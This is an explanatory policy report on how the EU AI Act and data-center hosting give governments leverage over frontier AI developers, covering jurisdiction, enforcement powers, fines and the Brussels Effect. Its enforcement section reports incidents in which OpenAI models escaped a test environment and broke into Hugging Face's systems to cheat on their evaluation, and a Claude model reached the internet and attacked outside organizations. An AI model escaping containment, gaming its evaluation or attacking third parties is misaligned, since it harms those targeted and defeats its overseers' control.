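# Market access rules and data-center hosting as sources of leverage over frontier AI developers

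## What are the two ways a government can gain leverage over an AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of the best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their headquarters in the United States. Other governments often want a say in how these companies test their models and what they release, but they cannot give orders to an American company as the US government can. They can gain leverage in two ways. The first is to set conditions for selling to their residents and firms. The European Union does this in its AI Act, which covers models offered in the Union wherever the developer's computers are. The second is to host the data centers, buildings full of specialized chips, where AI models run. A government can make demands of a company with machines in its territory.

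### What a developer sells, and where the computing happens

Developers sell the use of their models. Some customers pay for a chatbot subscription, while others, such as software companies, pay each time their programs send the model a request. The model normally stays on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers receive only the answers. A developer can therefore serve a whole country without having any servers there.

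This service relies on two main kinds of computing. Training produces a model by running enormous quantities of data through a large cluster of chips, often for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Some inference is for internal deployment, in which developers use their models inside the company, for instance to write code or help with research. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact split between training and inference. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the International Energy Agency sees a decisive shift of energy use toward inference, while the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI found the trend unclear in 2025.

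Inference is more tied to location than training is. Users are waiting for an answer, so Brookings expects companies to run inference near them, which makes it faster and lowers bandwidth costs. No user is waiting during training, so it can happen almost anywhere with enough chips and power, although copyright law may make it difficult in some countries.

According to *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the delay is not yet a significant factor in most uses of AI. That seems right for chatbots, because a signal crosses the Atlantic and returns in roughly a tenth of a second, while the model may take several seconds to write its reply. Delay matters more for industrial robots, self-driving cars and live translation, and the report predicts that such uses will grow. The report also gives a legal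 reason for local inference, which is that many countries have privacy and data-sovereignty rules that require companies to run some workloads domestically. Some of the inference in a country is therefore there because its customers are there and its rules keep the work close to them.

### The chain of firms behind a data center

AI developers often run their chatbots in data centers that other companies operate. One party owns the land, and a utility supplies the electricity or the site burns gas in its own turbines, as xAI's Colossus facility in Tennessee does. A data-center operator puts up the building and keeps it cool and powered. A cloud company fills it with chips and rents their use to the developer. One firm may fill several of these roles. Google owns chips, runs a cloud business and trains its own frontier models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies such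 as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, or "compute," at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database.

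Much of Anthropic's compute sits on an Amazon campus in Indiana. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor xAI, and part of a second xAI site, for up to $15 billion a year. If officials in Tennessee ordered Colossus 1 to shut down, the order would go to xAI, but Anthropic would lose the capacity. A host government that wants something from a developer will often face this problem. It has direct power over the data center's owner, but its pressure reaches the developer through a contract that the government did not write and may never have seen.

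Developers can also sell through intermediaries. Microsoft and Amazon offer OpenAI's models to their own cloud customers on computers that OpenAI does not operate. Epoch AI guesses that counting the compute Microsoft uses for this would raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter.

Not every AI data center serves a frontier developer. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years before, and Epoch AI estimates that this was 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute then in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably account for less than half. The rest is used for work such as ranking social-media feeds, generating images and running models from smaller developers. Epoch AI describes these figures as tentative and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share. For now, though, a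 country can host many AI chips but very few whose loss would matter to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Market, host and home

A state can be a developer's market state, host state or home state, or a combination of these. It is a market state if its residents and firms buy the developer's services, and a union such as the EU also counts. It is a host state if it contains data centers the developer uses. It is the home state if the developer is based there, and the developer must obey its orders before anyone else's. The United States is all three for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most other countries are one or two, rarely to the same degree.

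Across the AI industry, the country where a supplier has its headquarters can differ from the country its products come from. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, sorted the industry's inputs, from helium to data-center capacity, into 137 elements and recorded which countries supply each one. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine of the elements, but only one comes from Swiss territory. Vietnam shows the reverse, with one element linked to its own firms and four to its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link alone is enough to establish government control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) includes a similar caution that a supercomputer's location does not establish who uses or owns it, since companies rent many of these machines out through the cloud and some have foreign owners.

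The EU is the clearest case of a large market with little AI computing capacity on its territory. It has around 450 million residents, but according to the Carnegie report, it had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, compared with about 75 percent for the United States. All the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than the single Amazon campus that Anthropic uses in Indiana. Germany, France and Japan were once leaders in conventional supercomputing, but now have what Epoch AI calls marginal roles in AI clusters.

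Newer estimates give a similar picture. The American figure of three-quarters comes from a list of known computing clusters, and such lists have gaps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* says that an apparent surge in China's share around 2022 may have been an artifact of low coverage. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that uses customs records to track chips instead of clusters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this method, 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. It is reassuring that two such different methods give American shares within a few points of each other. The American share may also be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives the United States 78 percent of the compute that countries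 acquired in the first half of 2026.

Europe's share of global AI capacity looks unlikely to change much. In the scenario in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, Europe has 21 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2031, many times what OpenAI had worldwide at the end of 2025. That would still be only about 5 percent of the global total, because everyone else is building too.

The number of data centers in a country is a poor guide to the leverage it gains from hosting, because a count gives a modest server hall the same weight as a campus that draws a gigawatt. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The very large sites matter far more. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in*, reports that just over 60 of these were running or under construction in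 July 2026, with capacity equal to roughly 27 percent of all the AI compute in use. Three of the top 60 are in China.

A host government's leverage depends on what the chips can do as well as how many there are. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes a census of the AI chips that cloud companies offer to the public. The census divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop models, a "Compute South" that mainly runs finished ones, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. A government in the Compute South hosts inference but little or no training, which limits the activities it could hope to influence.

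### What counts as leverage

Leverage is the ability to get a developer to do something it otherwise would not, because refusing would leave it worse off than complying. It rests on a threat, stated or implied. The threat's strength depends on what the developer would lose, what the government would lose by carrying it out, and whether the developer believes the government would do so.

Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer $100 million to follow, and exclusion from the country would cost it $1 billion. A developer that considers only expected financial losses will comply if it thinks the chance of exclusion is above 10 percent. In general, it complies when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the state carrying out the threat, *L* is its loss if the state does so, and *c* is the cost of complying. If the rule would cost $900 million instead, the developer will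 comply only if it thinks the chance is above 90 percent. The same threat can therefore win a small concession but fail to win a large one, so a state's leverage depends on what it demands.

The loss, *L*, depends on the developer's outside option, which is what it gets if it walks away. A company that can find other customers, or move its work to another site within weeks, loses less than its revenue or rent would suggest. The state's own costs affect *p*. A market state that shuts out a popular model deprives its own hospitals, programmers and students of it. A host state that closes a data center gives up tax revenue and may deter future investors. A developer can see these costs as well as the government can, and the higher they are, the more likely it is to suspect a bluff.

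The Carnegie report comes close to this definition when it compares a large host of AI computing to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The report argues that even a single-digit percentage of world supply would probably be enough to do real damage "if it can credibly be taken offline". Most of the argument depends on that condition. In a bargain with one company, a government's leverage depends on how much of that company's own computing is in the country and how quickly the company could replace what it lost. A share of world supply is the wrong measure of this, since frontier developers use less than half of the total.

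Leverage also differs from jurisdiction, the legal right to give orders. Brookings treats the two as separate risks for the United States. The jurisdictional risk is that a host country's laws may compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The other risk is that if American AI came to depend on foreign sites that were expensive to leave, the hosts could gain "structural leverage" over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute. A country with one small data center may be fully entitled to demand the operator's records but have little leverage, because the operator may find it cheaper to close the site and serve the same customers from across the border. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, and that control over electricity gives the government leverage with little need for an AI statute.

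Law still strengthens a threat in practice by allowing fines. A government loses far less by fining a company than by banning its product, so a developer has more reason to expect the fine.

A Carnegie paper confidently argues that hosting data centers brings influence, because a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has invested capital in its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. The paper gives the countries where developers are based the first claim on setting the rules, but predicts that host countries will have a substantial say over safety evaluations and permitted uses. If that is right, the EU has a reason to want data centers beyond jobs and tax revenue. But the EU can already threaten a developer with the loss of 450 million potential users, and it is not obvious what the power to close a data center would add. A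 developer could give up a small country's customers with little loss, so the question there is whether hosting many data centers can make up for a small market. In both cases, the developer's home government may overrule the bargain.

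## How does the EU AI Act reach developers whose computers are elsewhere?

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have applied since 2 August 2025.

Suppose an American developer trains a model in Texas and serves its European customers from a data center in Norway. The developer has no computers in the EU, because Norway is not a member. But it has the same duties under the Act as it would if its servers were in Frankfurt, because it offers the model to people in the EU. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to it, and it adopts many EU laws through a separate procedure.

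### When is a model on the EU market?

The current text of Article 2, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, whether the provider is established in the EU or in another country. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and markets it under its own name.

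"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the Union for the first time. The Act defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay, so a free chatbot counts. Neither definition includes a condition about where the model's servers are.

These terms come from EU product law, which mostly deals with goods that cross a border, such as toys and machines. An AI model may never cross one, since customers' software can send it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Recital 97, an explanatory note in the Act's preamble, lists API access as a way of placing a model on the market, along with downloads and physical copies.

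The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give further examples, including cloud services, chatbots on websites and mobile apps. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

The developer in Texas therefore places its model on the EU market on the day Europeans can first use it. Selling through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft would not change that. The developer could instead clearly forbid any use of the model in the EU. If another company then built the model into a product and sold it there anyway, the guidelines would treat that company as the model's provider.

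### What must the developer do, and by when?

All providers of general-purpose models have some basic duties, and providers of the most capable models have extra ones. The Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk," meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the Union. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. One Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster of 10,000 would take around twelve days to reach that threshold at full speed, and perhaps a month at the efficiency developers reach in practice.

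A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the category, based on criteria that include its capabilities and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

If the developer starts training on 1 March 2027 and opens the model to Europeans on 1 September, its timetable looks like this:

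| When | What the developer must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-March 2027 | Notify the Commission that the model will pass 10^25 operations | 52 |
| Before 1 September | Appoint an authorized representative in the EU | 54 |
| By 1 September | Prepare technical documentation for regulators, and information for firms that build on the model | 53 |
| By 1 September | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data | 53 |
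| By 1 September, then continuously | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure | 55 |
| After release | Keep the documentation up to date and report serious incidents without undue delay | 53, 55 |

The first deadline comes well before the release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. Developers plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance, so they usually know this by the time the run begins.

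A developer established outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative in writing. The representative can be a person or a company, and gives the Commission someone to deal with inside the EU. It checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years after the model's release and answers the regulator's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission why. An American company not established in the EU would need a representative even if all its servers were in Frankfurt.

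Article 55 requires the developer to test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, stressed in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) that advanced models must undergo evaluation before they go on the EU market. But the developer does the testing itself and does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

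Much of the wording is broad. Article 55, for instance, requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without defining the term. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in many of the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that follows it writes down in advance how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The developer also submits a report on each such model it releases to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

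The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with mandatory duties. Under Articles 53 and 55, a developer may rely on it until the EU has official technical standards. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by some other adequate means. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done, therefore makes it simpler to show compliance. It also gives the Commission a detailed set of commitments to check a company against.

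### Does the location of the computers matter at any point?

The location of the computers does not affect whether the Act's rules for models apply. The 10^25 threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, wherever they took place. The technical documentation must state how much computing and energy the training used, but the Act does not list the data center's address among the required contents.

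According to Recital 106 in the Council of the EU's official text of the Act, every provider on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, regardless of where the training took place. This matters because training involves copying large amounts of text, and Texas law or American federal law might allow copying that EU law restricts. One reason given in the recital is that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

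The developer could move its European service from Norway to Sweden, which is an EU member, or back to Texas without changing its duties as a model provider. If it instead used a data center in Sweden to serve only Americans, then on the same reading of Article 2 it would not be placing the model on the Union market, and the Act's rules for models would not apply. Other Swedish and EU laws would still cover the data center.

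Some of the duties cover the computers themselves, even though the computers' location does not trigger those duties. Article 55 requires cybersecurity protection for both the model and its "physical infrastructure", which in the example would include the servers in Norway. A developer that left those servers easy to break into could therefore violate EU law, even though the servers have never been in the EU.

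The Commission can also request access to the computers that host a model in order to evaluate it. A regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out the details, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces its text. Access can include the source code, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators can get as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. The Commission can tell the developer to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

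This legal power is broad, but it depends on the developer's cooperation, because the Commission cannot send officials into a building in Texas without American consent. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it.

The location of a company's sites doesn't change its duties under the Act, but it does affect physical inspections. The July 2026 amendments to the Act strengthened the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the model behind it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) includes on-site inspections among the Office's powers over these systems. Inspectors can visit an office in Dublin or a data center in Sweden far more easily than a site outside the EU, which might help the EU verify what a company has told it.

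### What can the Commission do if a developer refuses?

The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, so a developer does not face 27 national regulators on these questions. The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

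Under Article 91, the Commission can start by requesting the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must explain its purpose and set a deadline. A developer that ignores a request or sends misleading answers risks a fine, even if it has broken no other rule.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts that advises the Office.

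Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer correct a violation or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns, take measures to reduce a risk. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These requests are in practice orders, because a developer that does not comply faces a fine.

For the developer in the example, a restriction would mean refusing requests from customers in the EU. The servers in Norway could keep serving users in other countries, so the company would lose its EU revenue but none of its computing capacity. A developer that had let people download the weights would find it harder to comply with a recall, since it cannot delete copies from other people's computers.

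In urgent cases, the August regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before completing a full investigation. The Commission needs a preliminary finding that a developer has broken the rules, and there must be a risk of serious harm to health, safety or other public interests. The regulation gives the example of preventing a model from being made available on the market.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million, however few of its customers were in Europe. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or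 increase it.

A fine is a more believable threat than a ban because it would hurt the EU less. But its force still depends partly on access to the EU market, because the Commission can collect most easily from a company that has assets in Europe or wants to keep doing business there.

### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission has not fined any developer under these rules or restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model. It has sent several requests for information and may soon open formal investigations.

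The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the Office expected companies to have worked out whether their models fell under the rules, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

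Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests went to leading developers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler's account suggests that some recipients had no models in the systemic-risk category, so the recipients probably included more than the best-known frontier developers.

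Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists some of the topics that the safety questions covered. They include protection against model theft by people or other AI systems, and safeguards for physical infrastructure. They also include the access that developers give to outside evaluators, what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations, and the monitoring of how customers use a model after its release.

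The Commission was thus already asking about the security of infrastructure that may be far from Europe.

Two incidents from the summer soon became the focus. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models did this to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations.

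On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to bring their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

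By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting the same day to discuss models escaping their developers' control.

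*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or January. But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

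#### Does the Act cover incidents during testing?

The cases may depend on Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act therefore does not cover them.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's text offers some support for this. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The preamble calls for measures throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission's guidelines count from the start of the main training run. Developers may also have to notify the Commission before a model is finished. But the exemption is in an article, which under EU law a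 preamble can help interpret but cannot override.

The answer may be simpler if the models were already on sale. The exemption covers only testing before a release, so it seems unlikely to cover further tests of a model that Europeans could already use. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, so it may have been available. But Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were on offer in the EU. A model that a developer has never offered there would be a much harder case for a market regulator.

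#### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

According to Stan, the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect. A slightly earlier figure, from June 2026, is in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. The two groups probably overlap, and both are small for supervising all the frontier developers.

How many staff the AI Office needs depends on what the Commission wants to do. A small team can send detailed questions and punish a company for not answering them. Testing a model in depth, with access to its weights and servers, takes more people with rare skills. If developers think the AI Office is unlikely to discover a violation, a large maximum fine will worry them less.

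Outside experts provide some help with enforcement. The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 members in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. The whistleblower channel may be especially useful when the evidence is on computers abroad, since employees can report it even if inspectors can't reach it.

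According to the preamble to the July amendments, the Commission should also give the AI Office enough money, technical resources and permanent specialists. The EU will set the amount through its normal budget process. Virkkunen has announced a separate effort to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, by 2027.

In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarizes. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked for the EU to be able to check those claims independently, including how much computing power a developer has used and how its models performed in tests.

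## When does a large market make developers comply, and when do they stay away?

A developer that dislikes a European rule can follow it everywhere, follow it only in Europe, or keep its product out of Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, studied why companies in other industries so often follow EU rules everywhere, a tendency she named the Brussels Effect. Strictly, the term covers only cases where firms apply EU rules to customers elsewhere without a legal duty to. A developer that complies only in Europe has still yielded to the EU's leverage, but people in other countries may gain nothing from its compliance.

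The companies rarely like the rules. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, says they have "involuntary incentives", meaning that they would prefer a different standard, but adjusting costs them less than losing the market.

In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her book on the subject, Bradford (2021) sets out five conditions for the effect. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, the regulatory capacity to write and enforce good rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to "inelastic" targets, which cannot easily move away. The company's product or conduct must be "non-divisible," so that a separate version for Europe is impossible or too expensive. Bradford argues that only the EU currently meets all five.

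### How much of a developer's business is in Europe?

The size of the EU's threat depends on how much of its revenue a developer earns there. Worldwide totals are easier to find than Europe's share. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had half-year revenue of $16.3 billion when it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gives OpenAI's revenue for the first quarter of the year as $5.7 billion.

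Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) concluded in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the EU probably accounted for at least 15 percent of the world AI market as a whole. They compared three figures. A market research firm put European AI spending in 2021 at about $17 billion, or 20 percent of the world total. The European Commission assumed 22 percent, based on the EU's share of the software market, and the EU's share of world economic output was 15 percent. These are rough figures that predate ChatGPT, and the first includes European countries outside the EU.

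User numbers also suggest a large market. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish them. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, more than a quarter of the population. The closest figure for Google is the share of revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It was 29 percent in 2024, though most of that revenue came from advertising.

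Suppose a developer earns $100 a year worldwide, $15 of it in the EU. The AI Act's maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide revenue, would be $3. Leaving the EU would lose the developer five times that much revenue each year, but it would also save the cost of serving EU customers. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, was 39 percent in early 2026. At that margin, the developer keeps about $6 of its EU revenue, so a year's exclusion would cost about twice as much as the fine. A developer that is short of chips might lose even less, because it could use the freed capacity to serve customers elsewhere.

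One year's profit may understate the loss, however. Customers who switch to a competitor may never come back, and a multinational company may not want an AI supplier that its Paris office cannot use.

The same example shows how much the EU could demand. If the developer could offer only one version worldwide, and a European rule made that version less attractive, the developer would be risking some of its $85 of sales elsewhere to keep $15 of sales in Europe. At equal margins, it would do better to leave Europe once the rule cost it more than about 18 percent of its sales elsewhere. Tests and paperwork are very unlikely to cost that much, but a rule that made the model noticeably worse at programming might.

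### Does the EU have the capacity and the will?

In Bradford's view, governments choose whether to build regulatory capacity. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows the risk of building too little. It made Ireland mainly responsible for overseeing several American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. The Irish regulator's budget grew from €9 million in 2016 to €23 million in 2022. But according to a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, cited by Siegmann and Anderljung, 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved.

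The AI Act avoids this bottleneck because the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but the AI Office's small staff could become another one.

EU rules need to be stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect, or companies would have nothing new to adopt. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes US federal regulation of technology companies as close to nonexistent. Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Where California and the EU have similar rules, a developer's compliance does not show which of them caused it.

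The EU's political will is less certain than its market size. Bradford's 2014 prediction that the greatest check on the EU's regulatory power would come from inside the EU now looks right. According to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, pressure from the US government and similar signals from European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act's implementation in 2025.

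### Why is it hard to escape a rule about consumers?

A rule has little force if its target can leave the jurisdiction. Bradford mainly contrasts capital with consumers. An investor who dislikes one country's financial rules can move money to another, sometimes within a day, but hardly anyone would leave France because a chatbot there lacks a feature. Bradford uses this difference to explain why the EU, which regulated consumer markets and the environment, gained more influence abroad than the United States, which in recent decades mostly regulated finance.

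Computers are capital in the AI industry, and developers can move them. If a developer moves its servers out of the EU but still serves customers there, the AI Act still applies. If a government instead imposed the same safety duties on every data center in its territory, developers could avoid those duties by building new data centers elsewhere.

Some customers can use a model that isn't offered in their market. A bank could let its New York office use a model that is unavailable in Frankfurt, and individuals can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Siegmann and Anderljung expect ordinary consumers to stay where they are, but think some businesses could move operations abroad if the rules became expensive enough. For most companies, moving would cost far more than complying.

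A developer cannot take its European customers with it when it leaves, but it can decide not to serve them, or to serve them later. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "supply-side elasticity." They predicted that companies might first develop an AI product for other markets and take on the cost of EU compliance afterwards. Bradford wrote in 2014 that companies could rarely give up the EU market, but they can often afford to stay out for six months, especially with software they can switch on country by country.

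### Which rules can a developer follow in Europe alone?

Bradford says that the last condition, non-divisibility, explains the most in her theory. Sometimes a company cannot act differently in different markets for legal reasons. For example, two global companies cannot merge in the United States and remain separate in Europe. In other cases, separate versions of a product are technically difficult to make, or they cost too much because the company loses economies of scale.

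Frontier models have both divisible and non-divisible aspects. Suppose the EU requires a developer to test a new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and the developer finds a problem and retrains the model to fix it. If it sells the same model everywhere, customers in Brazil also benefit from the test. Suppose instead that the EU restricts a voice feature that guesses the user's mood. The developer can check where each user is and switch the feature off in the EU while leaving it on in Brazil.

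Siegmann and Anderljung describe the difference as early versus late "forking," where a fork is the point in development at which the European version splits from the others. A developer that forks at the choice of training data may have to train two models, while one that forks at the user interface may need only a few lines of code. Tesla made a late fork in 2019, when it used a software update to limit its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

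Their analysis also gives a condition for when a company that has already made an EU-compliant version will sell it elsewhere:

*R* − *V* > *R′* − *V′* − *F* − *D*

Here *R* is the revenue that the EU version would earn outside the EU, and *V* is the compliance cost that rises with each extra customer. *R′* and *V′* are the same quantities for a separate non-EU version. *F* is the fixed cost of making the non-EU version meet other countries' rules, and *D* is the cost of developing and maintaining two versions.

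Suppose an EU rule on training data makes a model slightly worse, and selling that model outside Europe would lose the developer $100 million in sales there. If training a second model costs $500 million, the developer will sell the EU version everywhere. But if the $100 million loss would come from removing a single banned feature, and checking users' locations costs $1 million, the developer will remove the feature only in Europe.

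The AI Act's duties for the most capable models fall on both sides of this line:

| Duty | Can the developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | Not if it sells the same model everywhere |
| Protect the weights from theft | Hardly, because a thief needs only one copy |
| Follow EU copyright rules in training | Only by training a second model |
| Publish a summary of the training data | No, because anyone can read it |
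| Send documents and incident reports to the Commission | Yes |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | Yes, by refusing requests from the EU |

The Act requires testing before a model goes on the EU market, but not before it is released elsewhere. A developer could release the model in the United States in March, finish the required tests in August and open the service to Europeans in September. Americans would then have used the model for six months without whatever protection the tests provide. The testing requirement has the strongest worldwide effect when the developer wants to launch everywhere on the same day.

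Developers can easily vary safety filters, which block dangerous requests, by region. Concern for their reputation may do more than technical difficulty to keep the filters uniform. Bradford notes that some firms cannot risk signaling that they care less about other customers than about Europeans. Few developers would want to be known for a model that refuses to help build weapons in Europe but helps elsewhere.

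### What did researchers predict?

Siegmann and Anderljung's August 2022 report was one of the first detailed forecasts of whether the AI Act would have a Brussels Effect. It came out three months before ChatGPT, when the draft Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. They expected companies to apply parts of the Act worldwide, especially for medical devices and some software for managing workers. They also thought a worldwide effect was likely for some "foundation models," general models that other products run on, but that this would depend partly on whether the rules required changes as early as a model's initial training.

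The GDPR encouraged them. One study they cite found that 58 percent of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, as the GDPR requires for Europeans.

Writing slightly earlier about the same draft, Alex Engler was more skeptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. A factory saves money by using one production line for every market, but software is much easier to vary. Engler expected LinkedIn to apply the rules worldwide because its algorithms learn from a single network of users that is hard to split by country. But a firm that builds separate hiring software for each client could meet the Act's expensive requirements only for its European clients.

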